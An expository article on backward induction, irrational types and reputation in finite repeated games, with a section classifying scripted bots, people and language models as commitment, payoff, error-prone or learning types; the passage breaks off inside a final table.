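# Irrational types and reputation in games among humans, language models and scripted bots

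## Backward induction and the assumption that everyone is rational

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its standard models, each player has payoffs, numbers that rank the possible outcomes, and a rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Economists and political scientists often study series of encounters, such as a firm facing one potential competitor after another, or two parties deciding each year whether to keep an agreement. One expects reputations to form in such a series. A firm that ruins its first rival should deter later ones, and a partner who has kept an agreement for nine years seems likely to keep it in the tenth.

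Backward induction means solving a finite game from its last move to its first, assuming rational play at every later move. In early formal models of finite games, this reasoning seemed to rule out reputations if everybody was rational and knew which encounter was the last. Around 1980, several economists traced the problem to the assumption that everybody is rational. They found that a small probability of meeting an irrational player could make reputation matter again. This was surprising because the original argument is logically tight.

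### Three games, solved from the end

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. They also require *a* + *b* < 2, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1 the table looks like this (Row's payoff first):

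| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now let the same two people play ten rounds, add up their payoffs, and see each other's past moves. In round ten defection is better whatever the other player does: it earns 1.5 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. So both defect. In round nine, then, nothing that either player does can alter round ten, and defection is again better for the round at hand. The same reasoning covers round eight, and so on down to round one. Both players finish with 0, where steady cooperation would have given them 10 each. A thousand rounds would change nothing except the size of the waste. (An endless game is another matter. It has no last round for the argument to start from, and many cooperative outcomes are then possible.)

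Kreps and colleagues called this result "disturbing" because it conflicted with experiments. By 1982 researchers had run a very large number of experiments on this game, and both players commonly cooperated for at least some time and so earned more than the theory said rational players could.

The second game comes from *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), by the German economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one potential competitor decides whether to enter the market. The competitors decide in a fixed order, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If one enters, the store either accommodates it by sharing the market or fights it with a price war that hurts both.

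| | Entrant | Store | Entrant, rescaled | Store, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 1 | 5 | 0 | *a* |
| **Enters, store accommodates** | 2 | 2 | *b* | 0 |
| **Enters, store fights** | 0 | 0 | *b* − 1 | −1 |

The two left columns show Selten's numbers. The other two show the version that Kreps and Wilson (1982) used in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, with *a* > 1 and *b* between 0 and 1. Selten's game is the case *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5 with the units changed, so both versions lead to the same conclusions.

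Backward induction starts in town 20, the last one. If the competitor there enters, the store gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting, and it has no later competitors to deter, so it accommodates. The competitor foresees this and enters, because it gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out. In town 19, a price war would cost the store 2 and deter no one, because competitor 20 will enter anyway. So the store accommodates there too, and competitor 19 enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters, the store always accommodates, and it collects 40 in total.

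Suppose instead that the store fights every entry until the last three towns. If its threat works from the start, it earns 5 in each of the first 17 towns and 2 in each of the last three, for a total of 91. Even if it has to fight ten competitors before the threat works, it earns 41, one more than backward induction gives it. Selten thought the induction was valid but would not have acted on it. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes his remark that in the store's place he "would follow deterrence theory". He had the impression that mathematically trained people see that the argument is correct but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

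The third game has the starkest arithmetic. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns. Whoever has the move can take, which ends the game, or pass. Each pass costs the passer a little if the other player takes next, and raises the total that the two will share. Robert Rosenthal, then at Bell Laboratories, introduced the game as a numbered example in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981), and it later acquired the name "centipede" from the look of its diagram, a long body with a leg at each move. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, gives payoffs for a game of any even length. With six moves they are:

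| If play ends when … | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Ann takes at move 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bob takes at move 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Bob passes at move 6 | 8 | 7 |

At move 6 Bob prefers 8 to 7 and takes. At move 5 Ann therefore gets 6 from taking or 5 from passing, so she takes. By the same reasoning, taking is better by one at every earlier move, so Ann takes at move 1 and the players get 2 and 1 instead of 8 and 7. In the 100-move version that Kaneko and Ishikawa discuss, backward induction gives each player 2 when both could have had about 200.

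Rosenthal was bothered by how much backward induction relies on other people being rational. He used to ask people he knew a simpler question. You can take *x* dollars for certain, or you can let a stranger decide whether you both get nothing or you get a million dollars and the stranger gets one dollar. How large must *x* be for you to be indifferent between the two options? A rational stranger would take the dollar, so in theory the answer is a million. Even when Rosenthal described the stranger as very sensible, people always named a smaller amount. He concluded that when enough is at stake, nobody treats the rationality of others as "absolutely dependable". He thought they might be right, because the other player may make a mistake, may not find it worth the effort to analyse the whole game, or may have a different idea of what rationality requires.

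Rosenthal also showed how quickly such doubts build up. He assumed that each player chooses the better of two options with a probability that grows with the difference between them. In his version of the centipede, the last player then passes 10% of the time. Because of that small chance, the player before expects to lose less by passing, and does so 22% of the time. Earlier in the game the probability of passing reaches one, whereas backward induction predicts that players would stop.

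### What the players have to know

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge of rationality means that this holds for the fact that all the players are rational. Backward induction needs more of these levels of knowledge the further back it goes, which is easiest to see in the six-move centipede game.

At move 6, Bob only needs to be rational himself to take. At move 5, Ann must also know that Bob is rational, or she might pass in the hope that he will pass too. At move 4, Bob takes because he expects Ann to take at move 5, so he must know that she knows that he is rational. At move 1, Ann must know that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob is rational. Six moves therefore require five layers of knowledge, and a hundred moves would require ninety-nine. Theorists assume common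 knowledge of rationality because it provides enough layers for a game of any length.

The other two games require the same layers of knowledge. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defection in the last round follows from each player's own payoffs, but extending the argument to the round before requires each player to know that the other will defect at the end no matter what. In the chain-store game, competitor 20 must know that the store loses by fighting, the store must know in town 19 that competitor 20 knows this, and competitor 19 must know that the store knows it. Kreps and Wilson report Paul Milgrom's observation that the store may have reason to fight early entries even when every competitor knows that it loses by fighting. This can happen if none is sure that the others know, because the store may want to impress those who might be in doubt. Selten's argument therefore requires the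 store's losses from fighting to be common knowledge, not just known to every competitor.

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality is enough to guarantee the backward induction outcome in every finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. The proof assumes that each player would choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

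This last clause was criticized. In the centipede, Ann is predicted to take at once because of what Bob would do if she passed. But if she passed, Bob would have seen her do something that, by the argument, a rational player does not do. It is then unclear why he should go on believing that she is rational and reason about moves 3 and 5 as though she were. Rosenthal had already raised a question of this kind in 1981. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, argues that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies once somebody had left the predicted path. Samet (1993) sorted the published opinions into three groups, only one of which accepted both that common knowledge of rationality is possible in such games and that it leads to the backward-induction outcome.

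Aumann's 1998 note removes part of the difficulty by showing that, for the centipede, it is enough to assume common knowledge, at the start of play, that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. The argument uses only what comes before a move, not what would come after it. Under this assumption, there is a latest move that play could reach. If it is not the first move, the player who moves just before it knows that the game will end on the next turn and would have earned one more by taking. A rational player would have taken, so play could not have got that far, and the latest reachable move must be the first.

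The two sides are partly answering different questions. Aumann's theorems establish what follows if the assumption holds when play begins. They don't apply to Bob's choice at move 2 after Ann has passed, because by then the assumption has already failed. Binmore later wrote in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. Aumann states explicitly that knowledge in his theorem means absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability one, so the theorem does not apply to a player who is only 99% sure that the opponent is rational.

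### Types, beliefs and sequential equilibrium

A theory about the player who is 99% sure has to describe the remaining 1%. Game theorists do this with types. A player's type is either a set of payoffs or a fixed rule of play. Each player knows their own type, while the others can only assign probabilities to the types it might be. The probabilities they assign before play begins are called the prior. For example, a store may be an ordinary one with the payoffs in the table, or one that fights every entry regardless of the payoff.

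As play goes on, the others revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a type is the chance that this type makes the observed move, weighted by its old probability and divided by the chance of seeing the move at all:

$$P(\text{fighter}\mid\text{fight})=\frac{P(\text{fight}\mid\text{fighter})\,P(\text{fighter})}{P(\text{fight}\mid\text{fighter})\,P(\text{fighter})+P(\text{fight}\mid\text{ordinary})\,P(\text{ordinary})}$$

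Say that the prior for the fighter is 10%, and that an ordinary store would fight half the time:

- The store fights the first entry: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.
- The store accommodates it: 0, since a fighter never does.

The store's reputation for being a fighter is this running probability, which rose from 10% to 18% after the fight. If ordinary stores also fought every time, competitors would learn nothing from a fight and the probability would stay at 10%.

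Beliefs now depend on what the players do, and what they do depends on beliefs, so a solution has to specify both together. The usual starting point, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. This requirement is too weak here. In a chain-store game with a single town, it is a Nash equilibrium for the competitor to stay out and the store to plan to fight if the competitor enters, because the store never has to carry out its threat. But a rational store would back down if the competitor did enter.

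Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium closes this gap. It consists of a strategy for every player and a set of beliefs. At every point where a player could move, including points that play never reaches, the rest of that player's strategy must be optimal given their beliefs and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

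Bayes' rule doesn't apply after a move to which the equilibrium gave no chance, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The theorist has to choose what the surprised player believes. Kreps and Wilson admit that their choice is "somewhat arbitrary", though some choices would destroy the equilibrium. Bob faces a similar problem at move 2. Types ease it, because if Bob thought from the start that Ann might be the sort of person who passes, her pass does not contradict what he believed, and he can learn from it.

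How much that possibility matters depends on who the opponent might be. Someone who plays a repeated game over a network, against a partner known only by a screen name, may be facing another person, a language model, or a scripted bot, which is a program that follows a fixed rule and does not learn. A bot that copies its opponent's last move will still do so in the final round, because it does not use backward induction. What should a rational player do when unsure which of the three the opponent is, and what do people and programs actually do?

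## What counts as an irrational type

A tit-for-tat bot, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, may cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. A person may do the same because cheating a partner would make them feel bad, because they pressed the wrong key, or because they are new to the game and have not noticed that the last round is different. The word "irrational" can cover all four players, but they will behave differently once the stakes change or a new match starts, so it matters to an opponent which one it faces.

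### Four kinds of player

The history *h* is the record of moves so far in a match. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible *h*.

A commitment type can play only one strategy. Kreps and colleagues used such a type in their main model of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Column believes there is a small probability that Row can play only tit-for-tat. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) define commitment types generally as having no payoffs and a strategy that can be as complicated as one likes. Most of the literature uses simple types that repeat the same action whatever happens, or that randomise in the same way every round, such as a firm that makes a high effort two-thirds of the time.

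A payoff type maximises, but its payoffs differ from the stated ones. Someone who feels guilty about cheating might value defecting against a cooperator at 0.8 instead of 1.5, and so prefer the 1 from mutual cooperation. They would then cooperate with anyone they expected to cooperate, but still defect against a defector. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, used a payoff type to explain why people pass in that game. In their model, players believe there is a small chance that the other player is an altruist.

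A player who errs at random has the stated payoffs but does not always choose the better action. In Selten's 1975 model of the "trembling hand", as Weibull (2015) explains it in *Lecture 4* of a course on game theory, players make rare mistakes and know that they do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, made the choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs. In the logit version of their model, a player whose expected payoff from action *a* is *U*(*a*) chooses it with probability

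$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}}$$

where a higher λ means fewer errors. Take the last round of the prisoner's dilemma against someone who is sure to defect, so that cooperating costs 1. With λ = 2 the player cooperates by mistake 12% of the time. If all payoffs are ten times smaller, the figure is 45%, and if they are ten times larger, it is about two in a billion.

A learner's choices depend on experience, which can come from earlier matches as well as the current one. Camerer, Ho and Chong describe adaptive players who respond only to their own past payoffs and to what others did. Suppose competitors in the chain-store game estimate the chance of a price war, and each price war moves their estimate 30% of the way to certainty. With *b* = 0.5, they enter if the estimate is below 50%. An estimate that starts at 20% rises to 44% after one price war and to about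 61% after two, so the third competitor stays out, even though it has never considered that the store might be a special type.

Some changes to the game should affect these players differently:

| Player | Change | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment type | One round pays a large bonus for breaking the rule | Keeps to the rule |
| Payoff type | The same bonus | Breaks the rule once the bonus is large enough |
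| Player who errs at random | All payoffs in one round are ten times larger | Errs less often |
| Learner | The round is the same, but the player met different opponents in earlier matches | May act differently after the same history |

The bonus separates a commitment type from a payoff type only if there is a limit to how much the payoff type cares about its rule. Mailath and Samuelson call the distinction "not clear cut". A type that always plays a certain action can be turned into a payoff type by giving it 1 whenever it plays that action and 0 otherwise. Kreps and colleagues did the same for tit-for-tat. They let Row play anything but gave it payoffs that make tit-for-tat best against every opponent, so no bonus would change how Row plays. Their results still hold in this version, though the proofs are harder.

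A commitment type's payoffs are odd because they reward a whole plan rather than the result of each round. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, showed that such payoffs are unnecessary. For any commitment type, they construct a twin who adds up payoffs round by round like everyone else but is unsure what those payoffs are. The twin believes that its moves matter only against certain unlikely opponents, so it plans for them, and its beliefs are chosen so that the only reasonable plan is the commitment type's strategy. The twin and the commitment type make the same moves, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by watching them play. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that, given ordinary sampling noise, a researcher could not reject one model without rejecting the other.

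A single move cannot show that a player erred at random, because the player might have meant it. A theory of random error predicts how often errors occur, so testing it takes many players or many repetitions. Even then, kindness can look like error, since someone who would give up one dollar for a partner may not give up ten. A game that gives players less reason to be kind helps separate the two. In the usual centipede game, passing raises the total that the players share, so a little altruism could explain it. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, the total stayed the same and subjects still frequently missed the equilibrium outcome, so a wish to enlarge the total cannot be the only reason people depart from backward induction.

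No test within a single match can distinguish a learner from a commitment type. During a match, a learning rule turns each history into an action or a set of probabilities, just as a strategy does, so some commitment type would play identically. The difference appears only between matches, and only if the learner carries something over from one to the next.

### Scripts, people and language models

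A scripted bot is a commitment type by construction, and anyone who can read its code can check this without playing against it.

A person may be any of the four, or several at once. According to EconPort, an online resource for experimental economics, someone who passes in the centipede game may be an altruist, may be selfish and imitating one, may be trying out strategies, or may have pressed the wrong key. People also change with experience. Camerer and colleagues estimated that 24% of newcomers to a contest in which players try to guess a set fraction of the average guess were sophisticated, meaning they anticipated how others would learn. The estimate was 77% among people playing a second ten-round game.

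Language models are harder to classify. A language model is a program that generates text using its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had such models play repeated games. Before every round, their software wrote a new prompt with the rules and all the moves so far, then read the model's choice from its reply. If *w* stands for the weights, *p* for the instructions and *h* for the moves so far, the model chooses action *a* with probability π(*a* | *w*, *p*, *h*), and only *h* changes during a match. The model can retaliate, forgive or exploit a weak opponent, but the same history would always produce the same probabilities.

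Formally, a language model with fixed weights and instructions is a commitment type, usually with a strategy that randomises. Huynh and colleagues similarly define a model's "behavioural intention" as a rule that leads from past moves to the next action, and deny that its play reflects genuine goals. One of the two learning models in El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey's *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games* (1991) makes a parallel assumption about humans, that they learn about an opponent during a match but carry nothing over to the next one. A service that stores notes from earlier conversations would be a learner rather than a commitment type.

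The classification is less informative than it seems, because a rational player's strategy is also a rule that maps histories to actions. However, a rational player's rule would change if the payoffs or the opponents changed. A language model's prompt includes the payoffs, so its rule can change too, but only experiments can show whether it changes as a maximiser's would. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10 and found that cooperation depended on the size of the stakes. Such scaling should not affect a tit-for-tat script, and it gives a maximiser of the stated payoffs no reason to act differently. Results also differed between English and Vietnamese prompts. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify a type, because the instructions and their language also matter.

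An experimenter can give a model the same history a thousand times and count its choices, which is impossible with a person. This could help explain a result in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), where some of the 25 models often cooperated in the last of ten rounds. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake or may not be inclined to apply backward induction, and that the design cannot distinguish between the two explanations. But the last round requires only a comparison of payoffs, not backward induction, so the second explanation would have to mean that the models carry on as before without taking account of the end. One could test this by replaying the last round with ever larger rewards for defecting. A model that weighs cooperation against payoffs should defect once the reward is large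 enough, while one that is merely continuing a pattern should keep cooperating.

### Some hard cases

Suppose that an operator tells a language model to play tit-for-tat, and it obeys until an opponent puts it under pressure. Its type is the strategy it actually plays, including the lapses. In the proof by Kreps and colleagues, a tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner who has just cooperated, so one such defection makes it common knowledge that the player is rational. If the model lapses at random in 5% of rounds, a defection no longer proves this. If the prior probability of facing the model is 10% and any other opponent would defect half the time, the probability of facing the model after one defection is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.45), or about 1.1%, instead of zero. If pressure causes the lapses, an opponent who knows this may gain by applying it, which would be pointless against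 a script.

A script that plays tit-for-tat for 49 rounds and defects from round 50 onwards is still one commitment type, because its strategy included the switch from the start. It is not adaptive either, since the switch depends on the round number and not on the opponent. But the opponent cannot tell from the first 49 rounds whether it faces this script or ordinary tit-for-tat. If the priors are 9% for ordinary tit-for-tat and 1% for the switching script, the ratio of their probabilities stays at nine to one, because both make the same moves in those rounds. Mailath and Samuelson make the related point that a long record can convince an opponent that a player will take a certain action, but not that the player is the type committed to it.

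When an online service replaces its model between matches, the new model is a new type, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to how it will play. In Affonso's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its successor, GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 6.3% of the time. Opponents who know about such replacements should give less weight to the service's past play.

People can also ask a model for advice. Someone who always follows it is playing the model's strategy, under instructions they wrote themselves, while someone who follows it only when they agree is using the model to pursue their own payoffs. If the person is selfish, an observer could distinguish these cases by seeing whether they follow advice to cooperate in the last round. Others may follow the advice at random, say four times out of five. Weinstein and Yildiz show that an opponent can treat a randomised strategy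 like this as a collection of fixed plans, each with its own probability.

### The objection that theorists add types by hand

Kreps and colleagues wrote that they admitted a "small amount" of the "right kind" of incomplete information. A critic may ask what makes it the right kind, other than that it leads to cooperation. If a theorist can add any type, and different types lead to different results, the theory seems able to explain too many outcomes.

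The theorists' own results partly support this objection. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that changing only the payoffs of each round yields only types that always cooperate or always defect, and neither type affects how ordinary players play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Kreps and colleagues tried a milder change in a second model, in which a player may prefer mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator. This can sustain cooperation, but only if each side has doubts about the other. If everyone knows that Row has the ordinary payoffs, Row will defect in the last round. Column will then defect too, whatever its type, and by backward induction both will defect in every earlier round. Even with doubts on both sides, some equilibria have no long-run cooperation. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that if it is common knowledge that everyone's payoffs are close enough to the stated ones,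 both players defect in every round, however long the game.

Weinstein and Yildiz's twins show that a committed player need not be irrational. But every possible plan has a twin, so the twins give no reason to choose tit-for-tat over any other plan. The construction also needs players who have elaborate beliefs and do not know their own payoffs, and Weinstein and Yildiz do not know how far it would work if players did know their payoffs.

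Kreps and colleagues defend the type differently, by arguing that hardly anyone has to believe in it. Even if Column knows that Row is not the tit-for-tat player, Row still plays tit-for-tat until near the end, as long as Row is not sure that Column knows this. Row hopes to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because both gain. The theory then needs much less doubt, but the doubt must still be about tit-for-tat.

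One could also drop the types and assume that some players learn while others exploit this by teaching them. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, report that such a model predicted behaviour better than a type-based model with random errors.

If 5% of the opponents on a platform are tit-for-tat bots, the chance of meeting one is 5%, and theorists don't have to defend that number as a guess about psychology. Experimenters had already created types on purpose. In a 1988 lending game that Camerer and colleagues describe, all borrowers earned 60 by repaying, but ordinary borrowers earned 150 by defaulting, while "honest" ones earned nothing by defaulting. Lenders knew how likely each kind was, but not which one they faced.

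This reply works only for types that are really in the pool. Bots that always defect are just as easy to write, and they would not produce cooperation. Players must also know or suspect the bots are there, because a rational player gains by imitating a bot only if the opponent thinks the player might be one. Players also can't find the share of tit-for-tat bots by counting the opponents who seem to play tit-for-tat. If the theory is right, some of those opponents are rational players imitating the bots, so the count will be too high. Only the platform's own records would give the true share.

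The reply does not cover the people in the pool, who have no code to inspect. It only partly covers language models, because an operator can report which model and instructions are in use, but this is not enough to predict how the model will play. Bots also do not help explain why people cooperated in experiments where they knew they were playing other people. To defend a type in those experiments, a theorist needs evidence other than the behaviour the type is meant to explain, such as how the same people treat a stranger in a single round.

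## Why imitating a tit-for-tat player can be rational

Kreps and colleagues added uncertainty about one player to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Row and Column still play *N* rounds for the same payoffs, where a player who defects against a cooperator gets *a* and the cooperator gets *b*. Row knows that Column has these payoffs, but Column thinks there is a small probability δ that Row can play only tit-for-tat, a rule that had recently won a prisoner's dilemma tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. If the game is long enough, this uncertainty makes both players cooperate in most rounds.

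Backward induction assumes that play in the second-to-last round cannot affect the last one. This assumption fails against a tit-for-tat player, which cooperates in the last round only if Column cooperated in the round before. Column therefore has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and an ordinary Row can take advantage of this by imitating a tit-for-tat player.

### A ten-round example

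The game is easy to solve by hand if the doubt is large. Let *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, and suppose Column thinks Row is a tit-for-tat player with probability 60%. Column will defect in round 10 whatever happens, so an ordinary Row has no use for its reputation after round 9 and defects in round 9. If both have cooperated until then, Column has two sensible plans:

- Cooperate in round 9 and defect in round 10. This earns 1 + 1.5 against tit-for-tat and −1 + 0 against an ordinary Row, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.1.
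- Defect in both rounds. This earns 1.5 against tit-for-tat and nothing against an ordinary Row, so the expected payoff is 0.9.

Column cooperates, as it does whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is at least −*b*/(1 − *b*), which is one half here. In round 8, an ordinary Row can defect for 1.5 and get nothing afterwards, or cooperate for 1 and then exploit Column in round 9 for another 1.5. Imitating tit-for-tat is better, and the advantage is larger in earlier rounds because more cooperation is still to come.

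So there is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate for eight rounds. An ordinary Row earns 9.5 in total. Column earns 10.5 if Row is a tit-for-tat player and 7 if it is not. Even when Column is fooled, it earns much more than the 0 it would get under backward induction.

The last rounds are harder to solve when Column starts out thinking Row is less likely to be a tit-for-tat player. If Column starts at 10%, it will cooperate in round 9 only if that probability has risen to 50% by then. By Bayes' rule, this requires an ordinary Row to have defected earlier with probability eight-ninths. Column has to allow for these defections, which changes what it does in the rounds before them, and so on. Kreps and colleagues call this end phase "very complex" and, instead of describing it, proved a limit on how long it can last.

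### The proof

Let *n* be the number of rounds left, including the next one, and let *q* be Row's current reputation for being a tit-for-tat player. The argument applies to every sequential equilibrium.

If it becomes common knowledge that Row is ordinary, backward induction works as usual, so both players defect until the end and earn 0 from then on.

An ordinary Row has a reason to retaliate when Column defects. A tit-for-tat player would defect in the next round, so an ordinary Row that cooperated instead would reveal itself and earn 0 from then on. Defecting earns Row more in that round and cannot lead to less than 0 afterwards. Column can therefore expect retaliation whichever kind of Row it faces.

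Column also has a simple way to bet on tit-for-tat. Suppose it cooperated in the last round. It can keep cooperating until Row defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. Against a tit-for-tat player this earns *n*. Against an ordinary Row the worst that can happen is an immediate defection, which costs Column one payment of *b*. Column's expected payoff is therefore at least

$$qn+(1-q)b \;\geq\; qn+b,$$

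and its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. With *q* = 0.1 and 100 rounds left, the bound is 9. Column risks losing 1 once for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100.

If Column has just defected, it can cooperate now, accept the retaliation, and bet on tit-for-tat from the next round. The retaliation does not change Row's reputation, because both kinds of Row retaliate. So Column can still expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.

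Row can secure nearly as much as Column. Kreps and colleagues show by induction that Column does no worse if an ordinary Row plays tit-for-tat than if it plays its equilibrium strategy, so Column's lower bounds still hold when Row simply imitates. And a player using tit-for-tat cannot fall far behind. If Column exploits it, it defects until Column cooperates again, and in that round it gets *a* while Column gets *b*. At most one exploitation can go unanswered, so the gap is never more than *a* − *b*. An ordinary Row can therefore expect at least

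$$q(n-1)+2b-(a-b)=q(n-1)+3b-a.$$

It remains to compare Row's options when Column has just cooperated. If Row defects, it gets at most *a* now and 0 afterwards. If it cooperates, it gets at least *b* now, and its reputation does not fall, so it can expect at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* from the remaining *n* − 1 rounds. Cooperating is better if

$$b+q(n-2)+3b-a>a,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n>\frac{2a-4b+2q}{q}.$$

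As long as this many rounds remain, an ordinary Row always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. Column therefore learns nothing about Row's type from watching it play, and Row's reputation stays at δ.

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, the formula gives 72 rounds at *q* = 0.1 and 702 at *q* = 0.01, regardless of the length of the game. If δ is 1%, an ordinary Row is therefore sure to imitate in all but the last 702 rounds, which means the first 298 rounds of a 1,000-round game and the first 999,298 of a million-round game.

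This does not yet prove that Column cooperates. But Column is facing tit-for-tat for most of the game, and defecting against tit-for-tat is expensive. If Column defects *m* times in a row and then returns to cooperation, it earns *a* + *b* over *m* + 1 rounds in which it could have earned *m* + 1. Each defection costs it at least the smaller of 2 − *a* − *b* and 1. Column could instead have cooperated until Row defected, so there is a limit to how many early defections can be worth its while. Each of them also provokes one retaliation. Adding these to the end phase, the number of rounds in which anyone defects is at most

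$$\frac{2a-4b+2\delta}{\delta}+\frac{2\,(2a-5b+2\delta)}{\delta\,\min\{2-a-b,\;1\}}.$$

| Prior probability of tit-for-tat (δ) | Row is sure to imitate while more than this many rounds remain | Most rounds in which anyone defects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 52 |
| 10% | 72 | 236 |
| 1% | 702 | 2,306 |

Some equilibria may include wasteful early defections, because the players can make their later cooperation depend on those defections. For each such equilibrium, another without the early defection is better for both players. In equilibria that cannot be improved for both players in this way, neither defects earlier than one round before the point in the middle column, that is, 73 rounds from the end when δ is 10%.

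Kreps and colleagues warn that these bounds are loose. If Column is certain that Row is a tit-for-tat player, their formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although Column would defect only in the last one. In the ten-round example with a 60% doubt, the formula guarantees no cooperation because it requires more than 13 rounds, yet the example has an equilibrium with eight rounds of cooperation. The bound of 702 rounds is therefore a poor prediction of when cooperation will break down. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model with human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

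The theorem also requires a game that is long enough given the probability that a player is committed. Weinstein and Yildiz note that if this probability shrinks towards zero while the game's length stays fixed, the equilibrium payoffs approach those from constant defection. A one-in-a-million suspicion that the other player is committed may matter in a game of ten million rounds, but it will have very little effect in a game of ten.

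### Doubts about payoffs alone

In their second model, Kreps and colleagues replaced the tit-for-tat player with one who enjoys mutual cooperation, so that *a* is below 1. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is of this type, then in one equilibrium both cooperate until the last few rounds. Defecting early would convince the other player that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both would defect from then on.

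Here there must be doubt about both sides, because a side with known, ordinary payoffs will defect in the last round whatever has happened before. Doubt about one side is enough when that side might be playing tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player's last move depends on what Column did.

Even doubt on both sides does not guarantee cooperation. Suppose both players have *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −1, and both know it. In a single round, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates with a probability of at least five-sixths. If each expects the other to defect, both defect and both are right. Cooperation happens only if each side already expects it, which Kreps and colleagues call "boot-strapping". A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating regardless of what it expects, so doubt about whether the other player is playing tit-for-tat has a more reliable effect.

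*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) finds the same problem in a one-round game where players privately know how altruistic they are. A cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist under the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is. This can happen when players would lose more by cooperating with a defector than gain by defecting against a cooperator. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, for example, the loss is 1 and the gain is 0.5.

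The twins that Weinstein and Yildiz construct produce the stronger effect without a committed player. For the tit-for-tat player's twin, each payoff has a small part that depends on its own move and a large part that depends on the opponent's move, and the twin does not know at first which of its own moves gives the higher payoff. It keeps to tit-for-tat because it believes that certain unlikely opponents will reward it for doing so. No reward can follow the last round, but by then the twin has learned from the opponent's moves which move gives the higher payoff, and its beliefs are set up so that this is the move tit-for-tat requires. Against an ordinary Column, the twin thinks its payoff is zero whatever it does.

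If Column gives tit-for-tat a probability of 1%, the twin can have that entire 1% instead. The extra opponents that the twin worries about can be arbitrarily improbable. An ordinary Row and an ordinary Column then face the same problem as before, with the same equilibria. Imitating tit-for-tat can therefore be rational even if everyone is sure that all players maximise their payoffs, provided there is doubt about what those payoffs are and what players believe about them.

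Doubt about the other player's payoffs can sustain cooperation in a long game only if it includes payoffs quite different from the stated ones. Even a small chance of meeting a player with such payoffs can be enough. Slight differences are not enough, even if every player is certain to have them. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, defecting beats cooperating by at least 0.5 in a single round, so if it is common knowledge that every payoff is within 0.25 of its stated value, defecting is still better in every case. Consider the last round in which anyone might cooperate. Everyone defects afterwards regardless, so a rational player would not cooperate in that round either, because doing so lowers the player's payoff now and brings no later benefit.

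### When both know that nobody is committed to tit-for-tat

To show how cooperation can survive when Column knows the truth about Row, Kreps and colleagues describe several possible states of the world, along with what each player can tell about the state:

| True state | Row is | States Row considers possible | States Column considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committed to tit-for-tat | 1 | 1, 2 |
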